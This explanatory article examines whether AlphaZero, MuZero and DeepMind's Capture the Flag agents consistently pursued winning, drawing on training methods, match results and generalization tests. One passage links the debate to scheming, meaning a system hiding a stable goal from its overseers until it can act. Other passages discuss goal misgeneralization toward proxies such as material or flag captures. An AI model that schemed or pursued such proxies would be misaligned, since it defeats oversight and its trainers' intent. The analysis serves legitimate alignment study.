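# Did AlphaZero, MuZero and the Capture the Flag agents pursue a goal? Consistent play inside one game and what produced it

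## The three agents and the disagreement about their goals

AlphaZero (2017), For The Win (FTW, 2018) and MuZero (2019) are game-playing programs from the London AI laboratory DeepMind. AlphaZero plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. MuZero plays the same board games and 57 Atari video games, and FTW plays Capture the Flag in the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. All three learned by trial and error, without human games to copy. Each kept playing to win, or in Atari to score, in many different situations within the game it had trained on. Researchers disagree about whether this consistency amounts to having a goal, and about what produced it.

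### Reinforcement learning, with chess as the example

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and then adjusting it so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent did. In chess, the agent observes the board, picks a legal move, waits for the reply and repeats this until the game ends. AlphaZero's reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. It received this only at the end of the game and got nothing for capturing a queen. Quanta Magazine (2023) describes a chess agent as accumulating rewards as it gets closer to its goal, which is true of some systems but not of AlphaZero.

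An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds the policy. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that takes the board as input and outputs a probability for each possible move. It can also output a value estimate, a number that predicts the final result from the current position, so +0.9 means the game is almost won and -0.9 means it is almost lost. The network contains no written statement of the agent's purpose. The reward shapes the network's numbers during training and plays no part afterward, which is one reason people can look at the same agent and disagree about its goal.

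Many game programs also search, or look ahead before they move. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes as a series of simulated games, 800 for each move during training. Each simulation starts from the current position and favors moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position the search has not yet examined, the network estimates that position's value, and the program averages the estimate into its record for every move along the path. The simulations gradually concentrate on the promising moves, and in a match AlphaZero plays the move that the most simulations tried.

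Self-play supplies the games to learn from: the agent plays both sides, at first with random settings and therefore badly. Training then pulls the network in two directions at once, moving its value estimate *v* toward the actual result *z*, and its move probabilities **p** toward the proportions **π** in which the search spread its simulations. Silver and colleagues write the quantity to minimize as

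*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and the last term, weighted by a constant *c*, merely discourages large ones. The search therefore teaches as well as plays. The network gradually learns to propose at a glance the moves that 800 simulations would have favored, and the better network in turn makes the next search stronger.

An agent's training distribution is the range of situations it meets in training and how often it meets each. AlphaZero's chess training ran to 44 million games, so it saw the opening position constantly and a board with six white knights (legal, if enough pawns promote to knights) hardly ever, if at all. The distribution's breadth is how many different situations it contains and along which dimensions they differ. The agent's domain is wider than the distribution and includes everything the agent can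 observe and do, which for the chess agent means every legal position and move. Some positions are well inside the domain but almost never came up in training, and these matter a good deal in the dispute over goals.

### The agents

AlphaZero observes the current board and the seven positions before it, along with details that the rules require, such as castling rights and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move in chess. Its designers gave it the rules, which its search uses to work out the result of each move and whether the game is over, but no piece values or opening theory. The reward was the result of the game. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, with almost identical settings, for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate instance for each game, so the one that plays chess was never trained on Go.

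MuZero keeps the search but replaces the supplied rules with a learned model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that turns its observations into an internal state and a learned function that predicts how that state changes after each hypothetical move. The game supplies a list of legal moves only at the actual position on the board; deeper in the search, MuZero relies on its own predictions. In chess it observes the last 100 board states, and in Atari the last 32 screen images and the actions that went with them. The reward in board games was again the final result, but in Atari it was the points scored along the way, so the natural candidate for a goal there is a high score. Schrittwieser and colleagues list the hardware they used for each game, which implies, though they do not say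 so, that they trained a separate network for each one.

FTW played Capture the Flag, in which two teams each try to carry the other's flag home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base, and a tagged flag carrier drops the flag. FTW observed the game in first person, as a human player would, through color images of 84 by 84 pixels. It could communicate with its teammate only through its actions in the game. Its network, which includes a memory, chose one of 540 combinations of controls 15 times a second, without look-ahead search.

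*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent rewarded only with +1, 0 or -1 at the end of each game learned nothing, since one number had to account for 4,500 successive choices. The researchers therefore rewarded FTW for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged, and let the weight on each event evolve. Thirty agents trained side by side. From time to time a weaker agent copied a stronger one's network and reward weights, and the reward weights were then changed slightly at random. So each agent learned from moment to moment to increase a stand-in for victory, and winning itself affected training only by determining which agents were copied. The researchers ran separate training series for indoor and outdoor maps, and none of the agents trained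 on any other game. *Science* published the work the following year (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, *Capture the Flag*, 2019).

### Habits or goals

These agents are evidence against a common description of classical deep reinforcement learning, meaning the agents of roughly the decade before language models took over the field. According to this description, training leaves an agent with a bundle of habits, each tied to the settings in which it was rewarded, and no coherent goal. A chess agent might have the habit of considering a sacrifice when the enemy king has castled and a bishop points at it. An agent with enough such habits can seem to have a goal while the situations stay familiar. In an unfamiliar position the habits stop working together, whereas an agent with a goal should find another route to the same result.

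Turner (2022) goes part of the way to this conclusion in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it and need not make the agent care about reward. Selection does not determine the agent's goal either. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain place, and that place holds the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, training a chess agent on wins also selects for pursuing anything that always accompanies a win.

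Turner expects capable trained agents to end up pursuing something that went along with reward in the past, such as getting the trash put away. The claim that trained agents are only bundles of habits and pursue nothing is therefore stronger than Turner's. A later note also restricts the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. That description covers FTW but not AlphaZero and MuZero, which use search, although Turner suspects that the main lessons carry over. In this respect, FTW is the more awkward counterexample to the argument.

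Turner's distinction between wanting reward and wanting the thing rewarded also clarifies what "playing to win" could mean. A reward optimizer, in the post's sense, would choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. No legal chess move offers AlphaZero that choice, since it can get +1 only by winning the game. Its play can be evidence about whether it pursues winning, but cannot show whether it would care about reward for its own sake.

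The dispute interests people who ask whether trained AI systems could scheme, that is, hide a goal from their overseers until they can act on it. Scheming requires a goal that stays the same across situations, so a system that has only habits could not scheme. If reinforcement learning already produced stable goals in the late 2010s, even goals confined to one game, then the claim that such training only instills habits is less reassuring.

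### Two ways to go wrong

An agent can fail in a new situation in two different ways, and only one of them suggests that it lacks a goal. Suppose a chess agent learns only from games in which the side with more material (the total worth of its pieces) goes on to win. Material is then a proxy for the reward, because the two go together throughout training without being the same thing. Now suppose the agent faces a position in which it can sacrifice its queen and deliver checkmate with a knight on the next move. This is a proxy-distinguishing situation, because winning requires giving up material.

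If the agent keeps its queen, defends accurately and captures everything except the opponent's king, but never checkmates, the game ends in a draw under the fifty-move rule. That would be goal misgeneralization, because the agent stays competent in the new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its trainer intended. If it instead leaves its queen where a pawn can take it and walks its king into the open, that would be a capability failure, because the agent plays badly and its moves can't be explained as pursuing any outcome, intended or not.

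A single refused sacrifice would not be enough to tell these explanations apart, since the agent may have overlooked the mate. A tester would also need to check whether it finds mates of the same length that require no sacrifice. If it finds those reliably and passes up only the ones that require sacrificing a queen, the material explanation is more plausible. If it misses both, it probably cannot see that far ahead. The bundle-of-habits claim predicts scattered capability failures like these. Goal misgeneralization does not support it, because an agent that competently hoards material across many unfamiliar positions has a stable goal, even though it is the wrong one.

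### The views in dispute

One view is that the agents pursued winning, because the best explanation of their moves in so many different situations is that they used their abilities to bring about that outcome. An opposing view, stated bluntly in *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, is that a program that gets no reward after training and never seeks out another game is not trying to win anything. A milder version accepts that the program has a goal, but only within the game. Those who accept that the play was consistent also disagree about what produced it. Some credit search and network design, because a program that simulates hundreds of continuations before each move can find a winning line that no habit covers. Others credit breadth of training, because when maps, opponents and positions keep changing, habits tied to any one of them stop earning reward,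 and only behavior that serves winning in general continues to earn it.

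## The case that AlphaZero and MuZero consistently played to win

A strong chess program almost always beats human players, even if they vary their openings, trade queens early or set traps. Some researchers consider this enough to say that the program has a goal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that winning however the opponent moves is the same ability as reliably steering the board toward checkmate. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that an AI wants an outcome if it brings it about from a wide range of starting points and despite many different obstacles. The definition does not cover what goes on inside the program or whether it feels anything.

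MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the extinction argument, defines goal-oriented behavior in nearly the same way, as persistently changing the world to produce a specific long-term outcome. Its example is a chess program that never goes easy on its opponent out of mercy or fairness, and that switches to another way of winning if the opponent blocks its plan. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* makes the same comparison. It says a chess program "aims" for checkmate in the sense that it makes choices, calculations and plans that lead there, and it uses the quotation marks to avoid implying human motives.

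In the discussion under *Chess bots do not have goals*, a MIRI staff member who worked on *The Problem* draws a fairly modest conclusion from chess. The staff member calls it an existence proof, an example that shows something is possible. In reply to the common objection that AIs will never pursue goals robustly over long periods, the staff member writes that chess programs seem to "coherently pursue a single end (winning)" through even very long games. The staff member then suggests that later programs could plausibly do with 2*n* or 100*n* variables what a program can do in a game with *n*. Chess gives much less support to this extrapolation than to the existence proof.

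One case is enough for an existence proof, but it doesn't show how often training produces such programs, or whether training produced this one. MIRI's own example is Stockfish, for years among the strongest chess engines. In the version that AlphaZero faced, programmers had written both the search and the features used to judge positions, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish's persistence therefore shows that a machine can pursue a win, but the bundle-of-habits description is about what machines learn. AlphaZero and MuZero test that description better, because nobody told them what a good position looks like.

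Soares qualifies the claim about AlphaZero by pointing out that an AI can persistently pursue a target other than the one it was trained on. Humans evolved under pressure to leave descendants, and a distant observer might have concluded that they wanted descendants, until they invented birth control. Evidence that AlphaZero consistently pursued some target therefore doesn't establish that it played to win, because the target could have been something that usually accompanies winning.

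### Where winning enters AlphaZero's training

To choose a move in a self-play training game, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations and picks a move at random, in proportion to how many simulations tried each one. If 600 of the 800 tried a knight move, it plays that move with 75% probability. It also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities for the current position, so that the search sometimes explores moves to which the network gave a low probability. Without this randomness, the program would tend to play the same game against itself repeatedly.

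When the game ends, the program applies the rules to the final position and records the result, *z*. It stores each position from the game with two labels, the proportions **π** in which the search spread its simulations and the result. An opening position and the position just before checkmate get their value labels from the same final result. Chess and shogi games that run past a maximum length count as draws. The program stops Go games that run too long and scores the board as it stands.

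Meanwhile, other processors draw stored positions in batches of 4,096 and adjust the network slightly after each batch. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 of these steps, or about 2.9 billion position samples. In chess this took nine hours, with 5,000 specialized processors generating the games. The adjusted network immediately starts playing new games. In AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, a new network took over only after winning 55 percent of its games against the previous best. Silver and colleagues dropped that contest, so AlphaZero's training never matches two versions against each other to keep the one that wins more.

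The result of a game can therefore affect the network only through the loss that training minimizes, (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖². Only the first term, which trains the value estimate *v*, contains the result *z*. The second term trains the move probabilities **p** to match the search probabilities **π**, and the search favors moves that lead to high value estimates. So results influence the choice of moves indirectly, by training the value estimates that guide the search.

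The squared error also determines how AlphaZero values a position. When similar positions lead to different results, the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average result, with a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose one position leads to 7 wins and 3 draws in ten games, and another to 8 wins and 2 losses. The averages are 0.7 and 0.6, so a well-trained AlphaZero heads for the first position even though it wins less often from there. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which was enough because its Go games could not be drawn. For AlphaZero in chess, "playing to win" means playing for the best average result.

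AlphaZero's reward does not depend on the size of the win. Among the sample games that Silver and colleagues published from the match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won one in 52 moves and another in 117, and both count as +1. In Go, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. The reward therefore gives AlphaZero no reason to capture an extra piece or surround extra territory once the win is safe. It also gives no direct reason to win quickly, although chess games can be drawn after 50 moves without progress, so a program that delays too long can lose its win.

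AlphaZero's search also uses the rules to recognize and score finished games, which complicates the case for a learned goal. A simulation that reaches checkmate returns +1 or −1 because the programmers wrote it that way, even in matches played after training. In the opening and middlegame, however, most simulations stop well before the end of the game, so AlphaZero relies on its learned value estimate.

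### The matches against Stockfish, Elmo and AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero against three champion-level programs, with 100 games in each match and one minute of thinking time per move. Its chess opponent was Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), effectively the world championship for chess programs. Its shogi opponent was Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and its Go opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero played half the games in each match with each color.

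| Game and opponent | AlphaZero's color | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish | White | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Chess, Stockfish | Black | 3 | 47 | 0 |
| Shogi, Elmo | White | 43 | 2 | 5 |
| Shogi, Elmo | Black | 47 | 0 | 3 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | White | 31 | – | 19 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | Black | 29 | – | 21 |

AlphaZero drew 72 of the 100 chess games, including 47 of its 50 as Black. A program that played only to avoid losing might have produced a similar record as Black. AlphaZero's 25 wins as White are harder to explain that way, because such a program would have had little reason to take the risks that winning usually requires.

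One published win shows AlphaZero persisting over a long game. The queens came off the board on move 35, leaving AlphaZero with a rook and a bishop against Stockfish's bishop and knight. AlphaZero then needed 82 more moves to win. In all the match games, Stockfish resigned if its own evaluation put it the equivalent of nine pawns behind for ten moves in a row. The researchers chose which games to publish, so this one illustrates the behavior but doesn't show how common it was.

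To vary the starting points, Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play a further 100 games against Stockfish from each of the 12 openings that people play most often, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database. They report that AlphaZero convincingly defeated Stockfish from every one. This is the kind of evidence needed under Soares's definition, because openings differ in where the pawns end up, which pieces leave the board early and how exposed the kings are, and a habit that works after one opening can be a mistake after another.

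The researchers also varied the thinking time and found that AlphaZero gained more Elo from extra time than Stockfish or Elmo did, while examining about 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Elo is a rating scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. If AlphaZero's value estimates had tracked some loose proxy for winning, a longer search would have been better at finding positions that scored well on the proxy but were not actually winning, and the gains should have faded or reversed. Silver and colleagues did not see this over the range of thinking times they tested.

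Computer-chess specialists, including Stockfish's developers, objected to the conditions of the chess match. The fixed minute per move prevented Stockfish from spending more time on critical decisions. One gigabyte of memory for storing positions was very little for a program running 64 threads, and the version of Stockfish used was already about a year old. Silver and colleagues had described their settings as corresponding to tournament conditions. The work had not yet been peer reviewed, as VentureBeat (2018) noted when the journal version appeared after months of revisions.

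That version met most of the objections. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a match in which each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC championship. Over 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored about 57 percent, down from 64 percent in 2017. The earlier settings may well have made AlphaZero look stronger than it was, although the two matches differed in other ways too. AlphaZero also won by a large margin against the newest development version of Stockfish, from January 2018, and against a variant with a strong opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. It won 91.2 percent of its shogi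 games against Elmo and 61 percent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

The dispute over settings is mainly about which program is stronger, and AlphaZero could have had the goal of winning without being the strongest program. But the settings also affect the evidence for goal pursuit, because a handicapped opponent presents fewer obstacles and persistence in spite of obstacles is half of Soares's definition. The 2018 matches are therefore better evidence of both goal pursuit and strength. The 2018 paper also reports that independent training runs reached similar performance, which makes it unlikely that the winning play was a lucky result of one run.

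Neither match result on its own shows that AlphaZero pursued winning rather than something that usually accompanies it, such as a material advantage. Silver and colleagues found several games in the longer match in which AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage in position. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* (2018), the laboratory's announcement of the journal paper, describes the program as willing to sacrifice material early for gains that come only much later. These games help distinguish the two goals, because a program pursuing material would have kept the pieces.

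Other proxies for winning are harder to rule out as AlphaZero's real goal. In the announcement, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had analyzed thousands of AlphaZero's games with the chess master Natasha Regan, credits it with a "very human sense of consistent purpose" across a very wide range of positions. He also says that AlphaZero increased the activity and mobility of its own pieces and reduced those of its opponent's. A skeptic could argue that mobility was the real goal. Mobile pieces usually help to win games, so a program that pursued mobility would play much like one that pursued winning. Telling the two apart would require positions in which the winning move leaves the program's own pieces with less freedom. AlphaZero probably handled many such positions well, given its results against Stockfish, but match scores don't separate those positions from the rest.

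### MuZero without the rules

MuZero strengthens the case for a learned goal because Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the rules from the search, including those AlphaZero uses to determine when a game is over and who has won. When a simulation reaches checkmate, AlphaZero gets an exact +1 from the rules, but MuZero has only its own prediction that the position is won. MuZero's search does not treat checkmate specially, and a simulation can continue past the end of the game. Training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result after the game ends.

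The training loop is otherwise close to AlphaZero's. MuZero plays against itself, stores the games and learns from them, but for each stored position it also has to predict what happens over the next five moves, feeding each actual move into its model in turn. With the indices for time left out, the quantity it minimizes is

*l* = Σ [ *l*ʳ(*u*, *r*) + *l*ᵛ(*z*, *v*) + *l*ᵖ(**π**, **p**) ] + *c*‖θ‖²

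where the sum runs over the current position and the five steps after it. The first term measures the error between the actual reward *u* and the predicted reward *r*. The other two do the same work as the value and move terms in AlphaZero's formula. Nothing requires the model's internal state to resemble a chessboard. It only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and moves, so the model keeps whatever helps it to predict who will win and may lose everything else.

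Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero for a million steps in each domain and rated it in the board games through matches against AlphaZero, with 800 simulations per move on both sides. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its network did less computation per position. This matters to the dispute over goals mainly because it shows that a program can play at AlphaZero's level when information about winning enters only through training, with no code in the search that identifies which final positions are wins. The designers still supplied a search that prefers moves with high predicted value. Tests with the search removed can address how much of the consistent play comes from it.

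In Atari, where the reward is points, episodes can last 30 minutes, so waiting for a final result would be impractical. MuZero instead learns from a target that combines the points over the next *n* decisions with the search's own estimate ν of what will follow:

*z* = *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*u*ₙ + γⁿν

The discount γ is 0.997, which makes each point worth slightly less for every decision before the agent gets it. After about 230 decisions, or roughly 15 seconds of play, a point is worth half as much. If MuZero could take either 100 points now or 150 points 15 seconds later, this target would favor the 100. If training instills a goal, it would therefore be a high score weighted toward the near future, which can differ from the highest final score when waiting would earn more points. In board games the discount is 1, so a distant win counts as much as an immediate one.

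MuZero's Atari results were the best of any agent at the time. Scores are usually scaled against a human tester's, so that 100 percent means human level. Across the 57 games, MuZero's median was 2,041 percent and its mean 4,999 percent, against 1,921 and 4,025 percent for R2D2, the previous best, which plays without look-ahead search. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the games. A second version, which learned from about a hundredth as much play, still had a median of 731 percent. MuZero's mean was more than twice its median, which suggests that a few games had enormous scores, and neither average shows how it did in its worst games.

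### How far the tests went beyond training

AlphaZero had discovered all 12 openings by itself and played them frequently in self-play, which Silver and colleagues offer as a sign that it had rediscovered human chess knowledge. Every match that began from one of these openings therefore started in a position familiar from training. The matches show that AlphaZero could handle a lot of variety within its training distribution, but not what it would do in a kind of position that training had hardly ever produced.

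Self-play leaves gaps in what a program learns, because the program's own move choices determine which positions come up. In shogi, for example, AlphaZero often played one of the two openings most common among humans but rarely the other, deviating from it on the first move. AlphaZero mostly avoids lines it evaluates as bad, so it learns less about how to play the positions that follow. Randomness in training only partly makes up for this.

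The 2018 match from the TCEC championship's opening positions probably took AlphaZero furthest from the positions it met in self-play. Both AlphaZero and Stockfish judged that many of these openings gave one side a clear advantage. A program playing itself would seldom reach such positions, because the disadvantaged side would usually have avoided them. AlphaZero won this match convincingly too, though both programs lost more games than they did from the normal starting position. Any player who has to take the worse side half the time would be expected to lose some games, so these losses are not evidence against a goal of winning.

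AlphaZero had trained only by playing itself, so matches against Stockfish and Elmo were a change from training. Those programs evaluate positions differently and choose moves that AlphaZero would not. By the middle of a game, almost every position is one that never occurred exactly in the 44 million training games. Most of these positions probably resemble ones that did occur, though, and we can't tell from the match results how many were substantially different. Puzzles that people compose to be strange are a better source of such positions.

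The agents also searched far more than they had in training. In the 2017 matches AlphaZero had time to examine nearly five million chess positions per move, about 6,000 times the 800 simulations it used in training, and its learned value estimates remained reliable. In Go, MuZero's learned model performed as well as AlphaZero's exact rules with up to ten seconds of search per move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari the gains from extra search leveled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. These tests pushed the agents beyond their training in the amount of search, but not in how unusual the situations were.

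Atari gives the weakest evidence of consistency across situations, even though MuZero played 57 games, since each network learned one game and was tested on that same game. Researchers usually vary the start of an Atari game only by having the agent do nothing for a short random interval, which changes the timing of later events but not the levels or the rules. In chess, an opponent chooses half the moves and can lead the game into unfamiliar positions. Much of the variation in an Atari game comes from the agent's own actions, so an agent that has learned one good way through the game may rarely have to find another.

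## The case that the Capture the Flag agents consistently played to win

DeepMind's FTW agents had far less chance to repeat a successful routine in Capture the Flag than MuZero had in Atari, because the map, the teammate and the two opponents changed from one five-minute game to the next. Each agent trained on about 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play. Pairs of FTW agents, which used no look-ahead search, then beat pairs of experienced human players by a wide margin on maps that neither side had seen before. It is difficult to call this playing to win because the reward that trained FTW from moment to moment was for flags and tags, not for winning.

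A player who carries the enemy flag home scores only if the team's own flag is in its base. If an opponent has taken it, the carrier has to wait until somebody tags that opponent and touches the dropped flag, which returns it to base. An agent that knew only how to grab the enemy flag and run home would often be unable to score against competent opponents.

### A new map and new company in each game

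A program builds each indoor map by scattering rectangular rooms of random size over a square of 13 by 13 or 17 by 17 cells and filling the gaps with maze corridors. It removes the dead ends, makes the two halves symmetrical so that neither team has an advantage, and checks that players can get from one base to the other. Finally, it turns the whole map in a random direction. Jaderberg and colleagues added this step so that agents could not navigate by learning which part of the sky lies behind the enemy base. But the red team's base is always red, the blue team's is always blue, and corridors are always yellow, so a player can use the colors to work out roughly where it is, even on an unseen map.

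The outdoor maps are hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti. The researchers generated 1,000 of them in advance and reserved 10 for evaluation. Over 450,000 games, an agent in the outdoor series would have played each training map roughly 450 times, whereas an agent in the indoor series got a newly generated maze for each game. The results against human players come from indoor maps.

For each game, the system picked one of the 30 agents at random, then three others, favoring those close to the first in skill. An agent that the first would beat five times out of six was about one-seventh as likely to be picked as one of equal skill. The system then split the four into teams at random, so teammates in one game could be opponents in the next. Close matches helped the agents learn, because they would learn little from a game whose result was certain beforehand.

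### The inner and outer objectives

Each agent has a policy π, held in its network, and a table of weights **w** with one entry for each of the 13 game events. If ρₜ is the event that the game registers at step *t*, the agent's internal reward at that step is **w**(ρₜ). The two levels of training pursue different quantities, which in simplified form are

*J*(inner) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ **w**(ρₜ) ]

*J*(outer) = E[ P(the agent's team wins) ]

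where E stands for the average over random maps, teammates and opponents, P for probability, and γ for the discount, as in MuZero's Atari training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the inner quantity and takes the weights as given. Evolution adjusts the weights, along with settings such as the learning rate, to increase the outer one.

To decide when a weaker agent should copy a stronger one, the system used their Elo ratings to estimate how two copies of the weaker agent would do against two copies of the stronger one. The weaker agent copied the stronger one only if the estimate favored the stronger one clearly enough, and the researchers set that threshold at 70 percent. Each copied weight and setting then had a 5 percent chance of moving up or down by a fifth. At least 1,000 games passed before the next change, so that the agent's learning could catch up.

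Before evolution began, Jaderberg and colleagues decided which events were good and which were bad, giving eight a positive weight and five a negative one, with starting sizes drawn at random. Later changes only raised or lowered a weight by a fifth, so it could never switch sign. In DeepMind's 2019 announcement, Jaderberg and colleagues describe the agents as learning "from a single reinforcement signal per match", namely whether their team won. That describes only the outer level of training, since the policy itself learned from the stream of game points.

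The inner level discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, at 15 steps a second, so an event about five seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one, and an event 30 seconds away about one percent as much. The policy was therefore learning to bring about good events in the next few seconds. The pressure to win a match that might end four minutes later came almost entirely from evolution.

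The same arithmetic helps explain why agents trained on the win signal alone learned nothing. With this discount, a +1 at the end of the game is worth about 0.00000000000000000002 at the first step. Beginners moving at random also hardly ever complete a capture, so most early games probably ended in a draw, with a reward of 0 whether the agents' actions were good or bad. AlphaZero also learned from results alone, but its games had far fewer moves and it used no discount.

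### Training on stand-ins for winning

FTW's value estimate predicts the agent's own discounted internal reward, whereas AlphaZero's predicts the result of the game. The inner level of FTW's training never requires the network to predict who will win. If FTW had a goal, the most literal description of it would be a weighted mixture of flags captured, flags defended and opponents tagged.

All of these are proxies for winning, but they differ from material in the chess example because evolution kept correcting them. Early in training, the population put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Midway through training, the agents very often followed a teammate around, but they later mostly stopped. Toward the end they defended their home base more often, which is consistent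 with the larger penalty for opposing captures.

This process should keep the proxies close to winning wherever a gap between them would often lose games. It has little effect on behavior in situations that seldom come up or seldom decide the result. Suppose a team leads by one capture with ten seconds left. The winning choice is to guard its own flag, since there is no time to bring home another. But picking up the enemy flag still earns internal reward, so an agent that pursued the proxies might run for it. None of the tests that Jaderberg and colleagues describe isolates such moments, which are the proxy-distinguishing situations of this game. It is also unclear whether FTW could have recognized one. The screen shows a player's team, shield and flag status, and if it shows neither score nor clock, the agent would have had to keep count in its memory.

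### Tests beyond the training conditions

The evaluation games drew teammates and opponents at random from a mixed pool, so they measured how well an agent played with and against different players. The tests also varied several conditions beyond the range covered in training.

| Condition | In training (indoor series) | In the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Generated for each game | Generated from random seeds kept out of training |
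| Map size | 13 and 17 | 13 to 21 |
| Players per team | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Teammates and opponents | The 30 agents of the population | Weaker versions of FTW, scripted bots, 40 people |
| Opponents present | Always | Absent in one test, called fetch |

Jaderberg and colleagues report that FTW's play generalized to the new map and team sizes. A map of size 21 has about 50% more area than the largest training map. A player alone on a team has to both attack and defend, with no teammate to return its flag. A game with four players on each side has twice as many players as any training game. But the maze generator, colors, rules and controls stayed the same, so the tests differed from training in only a few ways.

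Forty people with first-person video game experience played in five tournaments of eight. Each first played two games against the built-in bots, then seven games with a random mixture of people and agents as teammates and opponents. They did not know which players were agents and could not communicate. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two FTW agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent on their own team, and even then their estimated chance of winning was 5 percent. In a survey, the participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

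These results show that FTW could work with unfamiliar partners. It had trained only with agents from its own population, which had learned the game alongside it. A habit that relied on a teammate behaving exactly as those agents did would have been useless with a human stranger. However, seven games per person without talking is a light test of human ability, and the researchers later gave two people much more time.

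FTW's reflexes might explain much of its margin over humans. It hit with 80 percent of its tags, against 48 percent for humans, and attempted a tag 258 milliseconds after an opponent appeared, against 559 for humans. An agent with excellent aim could win many games mostly by shooting at whatever came into view. Jaderberg and colleagues tested this by discarding some of the agents' tags in games against built-in bots, without retraining the agents. With its accuracy reduced to 40 percent, below the human level, FTW still won about 90 percent of the time. At human-like accuracy it won more often than people did, although its average lead in flags was about the same as theirs.

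The 2019 work also trained new agents that saw the game with a 267-millisecond delay. Jaderberg and colleagues report that strong human players won only 21 percent of their games against these agents and intermediate players 12 percent. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. This is better evidence of consistent play than the original agents' margin, because the advantage came from handling the flags, which decides who wins.

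### Fetch, the game without opponents

In fetch, two copies of an agent play on an unseen indoor map of size 17 with no opponents, and the score is the number of flags they bring home. The agents trained on Capture the Flag had never played fetch. For comparison, Jaderberg and colleagues trained other agents on fetch alone, with a reward of +1 for picking up a flag and +1 for capturing it. The average scores come from 10,000 matches.

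| Agent | Trained on | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | No training | 14 |
| Self-play, default game points | Capture the Flag | 9 |
| Population, default game points | Capture the Flag | 14 |
| FTW without the two-timescale memory | Capture the Flag | 23 |
| FTW | Capture the Flag | 37 |
| FTW without the two-timescale memory | Fetch | 30 |
| FTW | Fetch | 44 |

With no opponents on the map, FTW captured a flag about every eight seconds and reached 84 percent of the specialist's score. Every training game had included two opponents, and much of what FTW had learned was how to tag them, escape them and guard against them. If its play had depended on responding to opponents, it should have wandered or waited without them, but it kept capturing flags. It finished seven flags behind the specialist, perhaps because it spent time guarding against absent opponents, although the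 study does not test this explanation. The version without the two-timescale memory also finished seven flags behind its own specialist.

Fetch also gives evidence about which goal the agent was pursuing. By the ordinary rules of Capture the Flag, a team with no opponents has won as soon as it makes one capture, because nobody can catch up. FTW made 37. An agent that cared only about the result and knew it was alone would have no reason to make the other 36. FTW may not have known it was alone, since every earlier game had contained opponents and it could see only what was in front of it. The extra captures also did it no harm, so an agent indifferent to them might have made them anyway. Still, the simplest explanation is that captures had always earned reward and FTW had learned to make them. Fetch is therefore good evidence that FTW competently pursued a stable outcome in a new situation,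 but the outcome that fits best is capturing flags rather than winning.

### Two professional testers

The researchers wanted to know whether people could use ingenuity and teamwork to find a weakness that the tournaments had not revealed. They asked two professional game testers to play as a team, with full communication, against two FTW agents whose networks no longer changed.

The testers first played on one fixed map, which the researchers had kept out of training and describe as particularly complex. They used exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, drew maps of those routes, and coordinated their captures to avoid them. After six hours of practice, the testers won consistently.

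The researchers then generated a new map for every game, as in training, and now the testers could not find a strategy that won consistently. Even after twelve hours of practice, they won 25 percent of the games, drew 6.3 percent and lost the rest.

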